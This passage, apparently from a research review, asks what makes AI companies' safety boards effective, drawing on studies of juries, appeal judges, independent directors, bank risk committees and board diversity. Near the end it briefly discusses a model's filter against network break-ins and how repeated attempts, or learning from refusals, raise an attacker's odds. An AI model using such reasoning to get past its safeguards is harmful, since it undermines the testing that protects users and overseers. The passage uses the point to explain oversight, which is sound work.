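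Under a unanimity rule, a dissenter can hold out until the others compromise, but the other five can also wear the dissenter down. White dissenters did better in this position than dissenters of colour whose views were just as far from the rest of the jury's. The disadvantage was about 50% larger for dissenters of colour, according to *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, the researchers' summary on The Journal of Politics Blog. Kim, Yang and Kim (2024), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies"*, reproduced the main results. But the effect on private opinions after deliberation was no longer significant when they compared Black jurors with everyone else, so that part of the result depends on how researchers group the jurors.

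The racial makeup of jury pools affected verdicts in real criminal trials. In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010) studied two Florida counties where the jury pool changed from day to day, largely by chance. Juries from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool included at least one Black person, the rates were nearly equal, at 71% for Black defendants and 73% for white defendants, according to ABA Journal's *Juries Pulled from All-White Jury Pools Convict Black Defendants More Often*.

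The Black potential juror often didn't sit on the jury. Lawyers can reject a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason, and a lawyer who uses a rejection on that person has fewer left for others with similar views. Similarly, a board candidate who isn't appointed could still affect the board's makeup if considering her led the company to choose someone more cautious than it otherwise would have.

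### Appeal judges

Appeals in the US federal courts usually go to panels of three judges, and the courts assign the judges more or less at random. The judges are experienced, and they decide real cases by majority vote. Researchers have found departures from strict randomness, but Cohen and Dehejia (2025) report in *Judges Judging Judges* that these seem to have technical causes unrelated to the judges' politics.

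Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, studied whether having a woman on a panel of judges changes how her male colleagues vote. They compared men's votes on mixed panels with men's votes on all-male panels, matching on characteristics such as the judge's ideology and the year of the decision. Across 13 areas of law, they found a clear effect only in sex-discrimination cases. In those cases, a man was 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to support the person alleging discrimination if a woman sat on the panel. Panels with two women were rare, so the woman was nearly always outnumbered.

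If no effect existed in any of the 13 areas, and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one result passing the usual 5% threshold would still be about 49%. This result is more convincing than one that only just passes, because its margin of error comes nowhere near zero and because it appeared in the area where women were most likely to have relevant experience. Erikson (2022), in *Appellate court assignments as a natural experiment*, reanalysed the same cases without adding new ones. He compared only panels from the same court and period and found an effect of similar size, which confirms the original analysis.

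Boyd and colleagues found no effect outside sex-discrimination cases, but this result is more convincing in some areas of law than in others. They had 952 men's votes in sexual-harassment cases, nearly as many as the 1,075 in sex-discrimination cases, but only 147 in environmental cases, where they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Political makeup has much wider effects. Cohen (2025), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, examined about 640,000 decisions and found that panels with different political makeups reached different outcomes in types of case that account for about 90% of the total. Cohen and Dehejia studied how often panels reversed trial judges nominated by Republican presidents. In published cases after 2000, panels with one Democratic nominee reversed these judges 2.4 percentage points more often than all-Republican panels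 did. The difference was 6.5 points with two Democratic nominees and 13.3 points with three. The average reversal rate was 37%.

These figures allow a rough test of the voting models. If judges voted by party, only the second Democratic nominee would matter, because that nominee changes the panel's majority. If judges voted independently and Democratic nominees were somewhat more willing to reverse, each of the three Democratic nominees added would raise the reversal rate by roughly the same amount. For example, if a Republican nominee had a 35% chance of voting to reverse and a Democratic nominee had a 45% chance, each addition would raise the rate by between 4.5 and 5 percentage points.

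The actual steps were 2.4, 4.1 and 6.8 points. The largest came when a third Democratic nominee replaced the only Republican nominee on a panel where Democratic nominees already had a majority. That Republican nominee could not win a party-line vote, but seems to have lowered the reversal rate by almost seven points. A single Democratic nominee had a smaller influence on two Republican nominees. Each estimate has some error, so the pattern may be partly chance, but it suggests that an outvoted member can affect decisions through argument or the threat of a public dissent.

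### When one member moves the others

*Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2017) reports a very different result for academic promotions. It covers 100,000 applications for professorships in Italy and Spain, judged by 8,000 randomly selected evaluators. Adding women to the committees increased neither the number nor the quality of the women who qualified. Female evaluators weren't significantly more favourable to female candidates than male evaluators were, and the men became less favourable to female candidates when a woman joined their committee.

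This study had real stakes and a very large sample, so its results are hard to dismiss. One difference from the sex-discrimination cases is that the women evaluators had no distinct opinion to pass on. Boyd and colleagues found the same pattern across areas of law. Women judges voted differently from men, and changed men's votes, only in sex-discrimination cases, where the gap between women and men was about 10 percentage points. Kastellec, in *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts*, found that Black judges were more likely than others to support affirmative action programmes, and that adding a Black judge to a panel substantially affected its decisions about them. Demographic diversity seems to change decisions when it brings different opinions on the question being decided.

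People of colour on the punitive-damages juries preferred harsher punishments, but this difference was not enough to change what the juries decided. Other jurors may not have seen them as better informed, since no juror had special knowledge of how many dollars a company should pay. By contrast, Boyd and colleagues think that male judges treated their female colleagues as a source of knowledge about discrimination at work. Erikson's reanalysis is consistent with this, because women who sided with the plaintiff swayed male colleagues more than men who did so.

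Another possible explanation for the judges' behaviour is that some men went along with a female colleague to stay on good terms or avoid a dissent. Boyd and colleagues couldn't fully test this. The reason matters for safety boards, because members who defer to knowledge would be swayed mainly by experts, while members who want harmony would be swayed by anyone on the board who clearly cared about the outcome.

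The Italian and Spanish men may have reacted as they did because they felt that a woman's presence already protected female candidates, or because they were compensating for a bias they expected her to have. If directors reacted the same way to the symbolic appointment of a safety expert, they might become less cautious themselves, and the appointment could leave the board's decisions unchanged or make them worse.

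### How far the results apply to safety boards

Federal judges have real power and hold their posts for life, and the people whose decisions they review can't dismiss them, so a judge risks little by arguing with two colleagues. Members of a company's safety board who argue may lose their seats, and members of internal groups may lose their jobs. The panel studies therefore show the influence a member can have when well protected, and less protected members might have much less.

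In all these experiments, someone in the group had access to the evidence. Jurors watched the same trial, judges read the same record, and even when Stasser and Titus divided the information among four members, the group together had all of it. Discussion among a safety board's members cannot reveal test results that managers have kept from the board.

The laboratory groups were mostly strangers who met once, while directors may work together for years. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when each member had different clues. A board whose members know one another well might therefore share information better than Stasser and Titus's students did, though familiarity among members is different from a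 close tie to the chief executive.

Directors may also have conflicting interests. In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera found that group members who were competing with each other withheld more of the facts that only they knew and were more reluctant to abandon their first preference. A director whose own company buys the AI developer's products might be in a similar position.

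Random assignment also removes the company's choice of board members, which matters in practice. An experiment can estimate the effect of adding a typical security researcher to a committee, but a company choosing among 50 qualified researchers might pick one who rarely objects. That researcher could affect the company's releases much less than one chosen at random from the same 50.

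## Studies of independent company directors

Outside directors of listed companies face pressures that mock jurors and federal judges do not. The managers they oversee often help choose them and supply most of what they read. Researchers have studied thousands of these boards, but mostly by looking at profits, pay and the dismissal of chief executives, because few companies let anyone observe their board meetings.

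### Independence and profits

In *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Bhagat and Black (1998) studied large American companies over long periods and found that those with more independent boards did not perform better. They measured independence as the share of independent directors minus the share of insiders. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, as Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model predicts, but they found no evidence that this helped.

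*Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2013) found that board independence was correlated with worse operating performance before 2002 and better performance afterwards. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on accounting and corporate governance, and the main stock exchanges then began to require a majority of independent directors. These rules may have made independent directors more effective, or the earlier correlation may have reflected which companies chose independent boards before the exchanges required them.

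Researchers could also use the new rules to address the selection problem. Companies that already complied could leave their boards unchanged, while the others had to add outsiders regardless of company performance. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used this difference to estimate the effect of adding outsiders. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where this was difficult.

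In an earlier draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) measured how hard it was for outsiders to get information about a company by how many financial analysts followed it, how far the analysts' profit forecasts missed, and how much the forecasts disagreed. Across 2,897 companies, outside directors made no difference on average. But a one-standard-deviation increase in their share of the board went with a return on assets 1.6 percentage points higher where information was easy to get, and 2.2 points lower where it was hard to get. These opposite effects could explain why Bhagat and Black found no effect.

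The law changed accounting and auditing at the same time, and the companies that had to add outsiders may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the design reduces the selection problem but does not remove it. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) notes that some companies complied without changing a single director, because people they had classed as non-independent met the new definition. It treats these companies as a placebo group, since their boards became more independent only on paper, and describes clean evidence on the average effect of the rules as limited and contested.

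Chief executives may also have offset the change. Kim and Lu found in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?* (2016) that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their top executives through appointments and existing social ties. This did not happen at companies where the chief executive's social ties to the independent directors increased instead. The chief executive of an AI company could similarly respond to a more independent board by putting allies in charge of the teams that test models and report to that board.

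### Directors who are independent only on paper

A director can be formally independent and still be the chief executive's friend. *It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) found that 87% of the boards in its sample were independent in the conventional sense, but only 62% were also socially independent of the chief executive. The socially independent boards paid chief executives less, tied their pay more closely to results, and were more likely to replace them after poor performance.

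These findings are correlations, and a company that avoids appointing the chief executive's friends may be stricter in other ways. But the differences appeared among boards that all met the conventional test of independence, so that test evidently misses something associated with weaker oversight.

A director can also owe their seat to the chief executive without being a friend. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call directors co-opted if they joined after the current chief executive took office. Among the large, medium and small American companies they studied from 1996 to 2010, co-opted directors made up an average of 47% of the board.

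Chief executives with more co-opted boards were much less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. An increase of one standard deviation in co-option weakened the link between performance and dismissal by about two-thirds, so a bad year that would otherwise raise the chance of dismissal by three percentage points would raise it by only one. These executives also earned more, although their pay was no riskier, and their companies invested more in physical assets. Coles and colleagues read the extra investment as a sign that the executives could pursue projects a stricter board would have refused.

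The conventional measure, the share of independent directors, explained little of this. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive were associated with weak oversight, and those who joined before with strong oversight. The latter made up only 35% of a board on average, so they usually needed allies to win a vote.

A chief executive who has held the job for ten years will usually have a more co-opted board than one who started last year, and may be harder to dismiss because he has proved himself. Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option explained by length of service and found similar results. They also used the 2002 rules as a test, since these required companies without an independent majority to appoint new independent directors. All of these directors arrived under the sitting chief executive, so the reform increased both formal independence and co-option. The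 results mostly held. One weakness is that the study counts any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out.

An outsider can learn little from the measure about a company whose founder still runs it, because nearly every director will have joined under the founder. Whether the founder had a say in choosing them matters more, and Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation are supposed to limit that influence.

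Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, found that co-opted boards adopt more defences against takeovers, which protect managers from buyers who might replace them. But *The bright side of co‐opted boards* reports that companies with more co-opted independent directors innovate more, apparently because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. At an AI company, the same protection could help a chief executive delay a profitable release or rush a dangerous one.

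Financial independence is similarly hard to interpret. Bhagat and Bolton propose judging a board by the dollar value of the shares its members own, because they expect directors who own shares to look after shareholders. Anthropic presents its trustees' lack of equity as a safeguard. Both positions can be right because they have different aims. A director with $5 million in shares has a good reason to stop a chief executive from wasting money, but an equally good reason to approve a release that would raise the share price and put other people at risk.

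### What happens in board meetings

*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses the complete minutes of board meetings, which researchers rarely see. The minutes cover a year at each of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. They include 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, with 2,459 decisions and updates.

Boards went against the chief executive, wholly or partly, in only 2.5% of decisions, and in 1% of decisions on business matters. Managers offered the board more than one option about 1% of the time, so directors nearly always had to accept or reject a single proposal. In one case, a chief executive negotiated with several possible strategic partners, picked one, and told the board afterwards. The board's only decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later.

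The same boards look more active by other measures. They asked for more information on 8% of items and took some initiative on another 8%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or did not follow the chief executive in a vote. Requests for information could matter a good deal. At two companies, managers proposed an expensive early-retirement plan. One board accepted a single figure for the total cost and approved the plan almost at once. The other received detailed costs but still wanted to know who would qualify and whom the company would hire instead, and it withheld approval until the next meeting.

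Boards also removed chief executives more often than the public could tell. Four of the 11 companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive that year, and in at least two cases the board had pushed the person out. One of the executives pushed out had stopped reporting operating figures to the board as they got worse. After directors told him several times that he was not right for the job, he found another one, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

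Government ministers appointed these directors, who earned at most $350 a meeting, so they had less money at stake than most company directors. One researcher coded all the minutes, which also leave out conversations outside the meetings. Still, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach note that in earlier interviews, directors of large American companies described a similar reluctance to confront the chief executive.

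### Recorded dissent in China

Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to publish the name and reasons of any independent director who votes against a proposal or abstains. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) covers every case up to 2012, a total of 859 disputed proposals, and estimates that dissent occurred in about 0.6% of board meetings. Only one director dissented in two-thirds of these cases, and 92% of the disputed proposals passed.

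The researchers compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal to see who dissents. Those directors sat on the same board and faced the same managers, so differences between companies cannot explain their votes. Directors with social ties to the company's leaders were less likely to dissent, and better-known directors were more likely to. Lawyers dissented most often, probably because they understood the legal risk. Directors who were chairs or chief executives of other companies dissented least often, and several directors of OpenAI and Anthropic share that background.

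The prospect of reappointment also affected dissent. Chinese independent directors can serve at most two three-year terms, and those in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal. Experience in the industry did not explain the difference. First-term directors had reason to be careful, because 44.6% of dissenters were reappointed, compared with 55.6% of directors who did not dissent. Dissenters were also more likely to leave before their term ended (10.7% against 7.1%).

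Ma and Khanna (2016), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that directors were similarly cautious towards the person who had appointed them. Directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them had left, or in the 60 days before a chair left. Even then, they usually gave mild reasons and rarely criticized management openly.

Dissent seldom defeated a proposal, but it had consequences. Newspaper coverage jumped, the share price fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average, banks lent less, and the securities regulator almost always investigated. Over the next three years, the dissenters gained slightly more seats on other boards than their colleagues did. These effects depended on the dissent being published. AI companies do not publish how their safety board members vote, so a lone member cannot alert investors or regulators by dissenting.

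In the largest study of these votes, *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same directors vote differently when they have more to fear from weak oversight. They examined 878,193 proposals at 3,728 companies from 2004 to 2019, focusing on directors who had once served on a board with someone whom regulators later penalized for negligence at a different company. After the penalty, these directors became 0.46 to 0.52 percentage points more likely to dissent than unconnected colleagues on the same board in the same quarter. The average dissent rate was 0.27%, so their dissent nearly tripled, and the effect was still visible five years later.

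Nobody had joined or left these boards for that reason. Yuan and Zou, in *Governance by One-Lot Shares*, also found an effect without a planned change of directors. In a Chinese pilot scheme, a quasi-official investor bought a few shares in some companies, which let it question their directors as a shareholder. At these companies, independent directors dissented more than at others, controlling owners diverted less company money to themselves, and mergers turned out better. Both studies suggest that a company could get more scrutiny from its existing directors by changing what they stand to lose.

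Stronger penalties can also change who is willing to serve. Yang reports in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* that more directors resigned after a new Chinese law sharply raised their fines for failing to detect false accounts. The increase was especially large at companies where false accounts were more likely and among directors with more reputation to lose. The companies that most needed scrutiny may therefore have lost some of the directors best able to provide it.

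### Does rare dissent mean weak directors?

Dissent could be rare even on a powerful board, because managers may drop or change proposals they expect directors to refuse.

Board votes can look the same whether directors give in to the chief executive or get their way beforehand. In the Israeli minutes, directors at two companies thought the proposed budget was far too large. One board sent it back with instructions to cut it. The other approved it after the chief executive said that interfering with his budget came close to a vote of no confidence. A record of votes would show the second board agreeing with him, as it would if he had quietly made the cuts the directors wanted before the vote.

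Jiang and colleagues found that second-term directors dissent more than first-term directors when both vote on the same proposal, but that this difference disappears, and even reverses slightly, in comparisons across companies. They suggest that managers put forward fewer bad proposals when they expect directors to object. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not observe the proposals that managers held back, and companies with more second-term directors might simply be better run.

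A better test is whether companies improve when their directors become bolder for reasons unconnected with the company. If directors had already been settling every serious problem in private, extra boldness should improve little. Ding and colleagues found that companies with at least one affected director became 0.8 percentage points less likely to receive a regulatory penalty, from a starting rate of 1.82%, which suggests that the earlier silence had let some problems through. Yet even the bolder directors dissented on fewer than 1% of proposals, and most disputed proposals in Jiang and colleagues' sample passed. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from objections raised before a vote, so dissent is probably rare partly because directors settle problems in private and partly because they stay silent. The fall in penalties is less certain than the result on voting because it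 comes from comparing different companies.

Voting records also don't show disagreement that directors express while approving a proposal. Chinese independent directors must publish opinions on certain transactions, and *Consentient Votes With Reservation* (2026) examines how investors react to the tone of those opinions when the directors vote in favour.

For an AI company, the most useful evidence would be dated drafts of a release proposal, along with any proposals that managers dropped. If a safety committee has influence before it votes, the drafts should become more cautious after managers learn its members' views, or soon after a stricter member joins. Otherwise, the drafts should change only when test results or competitors' plans do. Companies could let researchers check this without publishing anything sensitive. The Israeli companies handed over uncensored minutes on condition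 of anonymity.

### Outsiders at a highly technical company

Duchin and colleagues' result is discouraging for an outsider who joins the board of an AI company, where the product is likely to be hard to learn about. But their measure of how hard a company is to learn about concerns profits. Dozens of analysts might forecast an AI company's revenue accurately while nobody outside it knows how often its newest model can break into a network. They also judged boards by financial performance, which a justified delay may reduce. Their result is still a reason to worry that outsiders who can't find out what they need will make worse decisions, including needless delays.

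Lack of technical knowledge can also make directors avoid a decision. One Israeli board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions, and the choice would greatly affect the company's results. The directors refused and told the people who disagreed to settle it among themselves. Several months passed before the board finally had to choose. If an AI company's testers and product managers disagreed about a model, a board that responded this way would probably leave the decision to whichever side had more power inside the company.

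Asking outsiders to do more oversight also has costs. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) found that boards monitored managers better when most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. These boards also gave weaker strategic advice, and the loss in company value was greater where the business was complex. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* suggests one reason more independence may not help: directors who spend more time on committees made up only of outsiders may have fewer chances to question managers. A safety committee could avoid this by keeping its votes independent while questioning managers regularly.

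Requiring a fixed list of tests before every release would also help directors notice when managers withhold bad results, as the chief executive did who stopped reporting bad figures. A missing result is a warning even to a director who could not have interpreted it. Directors must also be able to act on such a warning without worrying about losing their seats. In China, they were more willing to do so in their second term, when they could no longer be reappointed. A single, longer term would remove the concern about reappointment from the first meeting, provided that managers could not end the term early.

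## Studies of directors with relevant expertise

If outsiders struggle to learn about a complicated company, it can appoint directors who already understand it. In most industries, it is hard to tell whether such directors make a company more careful, because serious accidents are rare. Banks are easier to study because their share prices, loan losses and capital provide yearly measures of risk, and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 showed which banks had taken unwise risks. Many reformers blamed the crisis partly on directors who knew too little about finance.

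### Banks with more financial experts

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis and did worse during it.

Their 2010 draft covers between 193 and 322 US financial institutions a year from 2003 to 2008. Most were commercial banks, and each had more than $1 billion in assets. The draft defines an expert as anyone who had worked at a financial institution, held a finance job at another kind of company, taught finance, accounting, economics or business, or invested professionally. Even by this broad definition, only about a quarter of independent directors were experts, and more than a fifth of the institutions had no experts among their independent directors. JPMorgan Chase had two experts among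 its 12 independent directors.

Shares in these institutions lost an average of 40% over 2007 and 2008. A one-standard-deviation increase in the proportion of experts was associated with a further loss of about five percentage points. When the researchers controlled for property lending and similar exposures, this association disappeared in the full sample but remained among the larger half of institutions. The estimates imply that two more experts at a large bank with eight independent directors were associated with a two-year return 9 to 12 percentage points lower.

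Large banks with more experts also held less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. But they had lent no more against property than other banks, so there is no sign that experts steered their banks towards or away from the loans at the centre of the crisis. Banks with more experts were no more likely to receive government rescue money, although this is a poor measure of how risky a bank was, because healthy banks may have taken it too.

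A bank that already wanted to take risks might appoint directors from finance, but would have taken those risks without them. Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve risky strategies, but they could not rule out that other differences between the banks explained the risk-taking.

Other researchers reached different conclusions about the same crisis. *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?* (Fernandes and Fich, 2009) found that, among 398 US banks, those whose outside directors had more financial experience had better share returns, failed less often and received smaller bailouts. Mateus found that the better performers among 72 listed European banks had more banking experts on their supervisory boards.

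The two studies' results may differ partly because they define experts differently. Fernandes and Fich measured expertise by directors' average years of banking experience. Minton and colleagues counted both hedge-fund managers and business professors as experts, and only 12% of their experts were commercial bankers. Directors may learn caution in banking that they would not learn elsewhere in finance. But the studies also used different banks and controlled for different bank characteristics, so the definition may not be the main reason.

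A later paper, *Are outside directors with greater board tenure valuable?* (Fernandes and Fich, 2022), found that experience on the bank's own board was more valuable than financial experience from elsewhere. Banks with more long-serving independent directors limited their risks before the crisis and were less likely to need a bailout. These directors may have learned where their own bank was weak, though a well-run bank may also find it easier to keep its directors.

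### Why an expert might approve a risk

In a 2011 summary of their research, Minton and colleagues suggested two reasons why experts might favour more risk. The first is that experts understand how shareholders gain from it. Suppose a bank has $100 in assets and owes its depositors $95, leaving $5 for its shareholders. It then makes a bet with an equal chance of gaining or losing $10. If the bank wins, the shareholders have $15. If it loses, they have nothing, and the government's deposit insurance covers the missing $5. On average, the shareholders have $7.50 after the bet, a gain of $2.50 at the insurer's expense.

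A director who understands this calculation and has a duty to shareholders has a reason to approve the bet. An AI company's release can be the same kind of bet, because other people may suffer most of the harm. Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic can less easily use the duty to shareholders as an excuse than a bank's directors can, because their companies have public purposes. But shareholders still gain from a profitable release.

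The second possible reason is that people who have worked with complicated financial products for years are more willing to let their bank use them. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found that greater financial expertise on the boards of 200 German cooperative banks was associated with more risk and no better performance. Cooperative banks belong to their members, so pressure from outside investors is an unlikely explanation. Froneberg and colleagues suspect that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

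If experts approve risks because shareholders gain, a company needs to change whose interests its directors serve, but if they do so because the product no longer alarms them, it needs experts who have seen that product fail.

### Experts whose employers have a stake

An expert director may also serve someone other than the company's shareholders. In *Financial expertise of directors*, Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008) studied bankers on the boards of companies outside finance and found that the bankers influenced decisions, but not necessarily to the shareholders' benefit. Their 2007 draft covers 282 large US companies from 1988 to 2001 and sorts directors by main job, separating commercial bankers, investment bankers and other financial experts.

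A typical company in the study invested about 36 cents of each extra dollar it earned. With a commercial banker on the board, this fell to about 24 cents, because the company relied less on its own cash and borrowed more. The extra lending went to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities, rather than to companies with valuable projects they could not otherwise afford, where it would have helped shareholders. It also depended on whether the director's own bank lent to the company. Such loans are safe for a bank even when the borrower has no good use for the money.

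Companies with investment bankers on their boards made worse acquisitions. Their shares did about one percentage point worse than other bidders' shares in the five days around a bid, a loss of $100 million for a company worth $10 billion. Investment bankers on the board generally seemed to lower the fees that companies paid to issue bonds and shares, but not when their own bank handled the sale.

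Companies that want to borrow may recruit bankers, so Güner and colleagues looked for something that affected the number of bankers on a board but was unrelated to the company's current plans. Commercial banking was in crisis between 1976 and 1985, and companies that filled many board seats in those years ended up with fewer bankers. The link between commercial bankers and investment held up in this test, but with weaker statistical significance. They had no comparable test for investment bankers, so that result is less certain.

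Financial experts without a connection to a lender or an investment bank had no measurable effect on these decisions. Bankers also had little effect on matters in which their employers had no stake, such as executive pay. In this sample, directors' outside interests predicted their influence better than their expertise did. Expert directors at an AI company could have similar conflicts if their own businesses sell it chips or security testing.

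### Experts whose job is to find problems

Financial expertise appears more useful on audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts. Güner and colleagues cite Agrawal and Chadha, who found that companies with a qualified accountant or financial analyst on the audit committee had to correct their published earnings less often. They also cite DeFond, Hann and Hu, who found that share prices rose when a director with accounting knowledge joined the committee, but not when another kind of financial expert joined.

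Neither finding is conclusive. Fewer corrections could mean that there were fewer errors or that fewer were caught, and a share price reflects only what investors expect. Still, the second result distinguishes between two kinds of expertise that Minton and colleagues counted together. Accountants know how errors get into figures, while fund managers' experience may mostly be in using figures to make money.

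Audit committees mainly check what has already happened against detailed accounting rules. Judging what might go wrong next is harder, and large banks often give this task to a chief risk officer, an executive responsible for risk across the whole bank. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) tested whether it matters how much power this officer has. The study covered the years 1995 to 2010 and 72 listed US banks, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

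The study's index of risk management combines six facts about each bank. Four are about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are about the board's risk committee: whether at least one independent member had experience in banking or finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

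Banks that scored higher on the index had smaller extreme losses. On the worst 5% of trading days each year, the average bank's shares fell by 4.7%. Shares in a bank that scored one standard deviation higher fell by between 4.1% and 4.4%. Banks with high scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more power. After Russia's 1998 financial crisis hurt many banks, those with the worst losses did not strengthen their controls more than other banks did, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is slow to change. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this caution by comparing each bank with itself over time, and by predicting its score from changes at other banks of similar size. The link with lower risk held in both analyses, but they acknowledge that changes in a bank's attitude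 to risk could still explain part of it.

It is unclear whether the risk officer or the committee mattered more. During the crisis, smaller extreme losses and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced, active committee, while higher profits were associated with a powerful risk officer. Over the longer period, only the officer's power was linked to extreme losses, and even that link disappeared when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time.

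They also found that banks with more financially experienced directors had weaker risk management. A board that trusts its own judgment may see less need for a powerful risk officer. This could help explain why the banks in Minton and colleagues' study did badly, since the study accounted for whether a bank had a risk officer but not for the officer's power.

### Risk committees and access to staff

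*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) compares banks that chose to have a risk committee with banks that had to create one under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law that required them at large listed banks. The banks that had to create one became no less risky afterwards.

Among banks that had set up a committee voluntarily, those with more risk expertise on the committee tended to have fewer bad loans and better returns for the risk they took. An increase from no experts to half the committee was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25% of the bank's assets, a large change given that the average was about 0.5%. On committees formed after the law, more expertise was associated with larger loan losses and higher profits.

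The same qualifications were therefore associated with opposite results, depending on whether the bank had chosen to form the committee. Banks that volunteered may have wanted someone to challenge them, while the others may have wanted only to comply. The others may also have been simpler banks with little use for a separate committee. The benefits of voluntary committees did not appear during the crisis, when large banks with a risk committee, even an expert one, had no lower risk than large banks without one. This conflicts with Ellul and Yerramilli's crisis results, though both samples were small.

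Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of risk committees in 2017, including 14 at banks. The chairs dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, usually without the chief executive present. One chair doubted that a risk officer could keep the job if senior directors began to feel the officer was not being straightforward with them. That gives the officer a reason to report bad news early, whereas a director who only reads the chief executive's briefings cannot count on hearing it early.

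These were volunteers describing their own work, and they reported little conflict. They rated how often they disagreed with managers about risk policy at 1.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the maximum). They also spent just over half of their meeting time on regulatory matters, which left less time for looking into new dangers.

A board can also use its expertise to set limits before it considers a particular deal. *Risk governance*, a study of US banks, found that those whose boards had adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept performed better and had smaller extreme losses. Similarly, before a model is finished and has a launch date, the experts on a safety board could decide which test results would stop its release.

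Together, the bank studies suggest that expert directors make a company more careful when their job is to find problems, they can question the staff who know about those problems, and they do not profit from the risk. Without those conditions, expert directors may understand a risk and still approve it. No study varied the three conditions separately, so the studies don't show which matters most.

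### AI experts on company boards

The lawyers Kaplan and Slutzky report in *Board Oversight of AI* (2026) that boards in many industries are asking whether they need an "AI expert". Estimates of how many have one vary widely. MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance* reports that the share of boards with an AI expert rose from 15% to 25%, but only 14% had effectively integrated such expertise by mid-2025. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites a figure of 13% for the large US companies in the S&P 500.

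Definitions are again a problem, because a retired telecoms executive and a specialist in AI governance can both count as having "technology experience" (Business Chief, 2026). The same article reports a finding by the Conference Board, a business research group, that 83% of S&P 500 boards had named AI as a material risk, but only 2.7% of their directors disclosed any expertise in it.

Axios also reports an MIT study in which companies with AI-literate directors had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points higher than their peers. Profitable technology companies probably find it easier to attract such directors, so the directors may not have caused the difference. The result also doesn't show that these companies are safer, because a company can raise its return on equity by borrowing more and taking more risk. The shares of banks with more financial experts did better in 2006, just before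 the financial crisis.

Calling a safety board member an "AI expert" doesn't show whether they know how to build a model or how one fails. In the test report imagined at the start, a filter reduced successful break-ins from 4 in 50 trials to 1. An engineer who builds models might see that the failure rate has fallen from 8% to 2%. Someone who breaks into networks for a living would ask how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of getting in at least once.

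Some people, such as Paul Christiano, have both kinds of knowledge. But even a director who knows what to ask needs someone to find the answer. For example, attackers might do better than 2% by learning from the filter's refusals, and she can find out whether they would only if the company's testers, or outsiders she trusts, run the attack again.

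## Studies of diversity on company boards

Adding an expert changes what a board knows, but a board might also decide differently because its members see the same problem in different ways. Most research on this idea counts the women on boards, since companies publish directors' names but not their opinions. Demographic diversity could change decisions by bringing a wider range of opinions, but few studies check whether it brings them.

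### Product recalls

Recalling a faulty medical product resembles withdrawing an AI system, because the company may learn of the danger before anyone else does and loses money by acting on it. In *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, Wowak, Ball and colleagues (2021) studied 4,271 recalls from 2002 to 2013 by 92 listed companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. They counted the recalls each company started and the days it took to start each one after first learning of the defect.

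Women held an average of 14% of the board seats. When a board's share of women was one standard deviation higher, the company started recalls of the most dangerous products 16 days sooner on average, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study. It also made 30% more recalls for minor defects, or about three more over the whole period.

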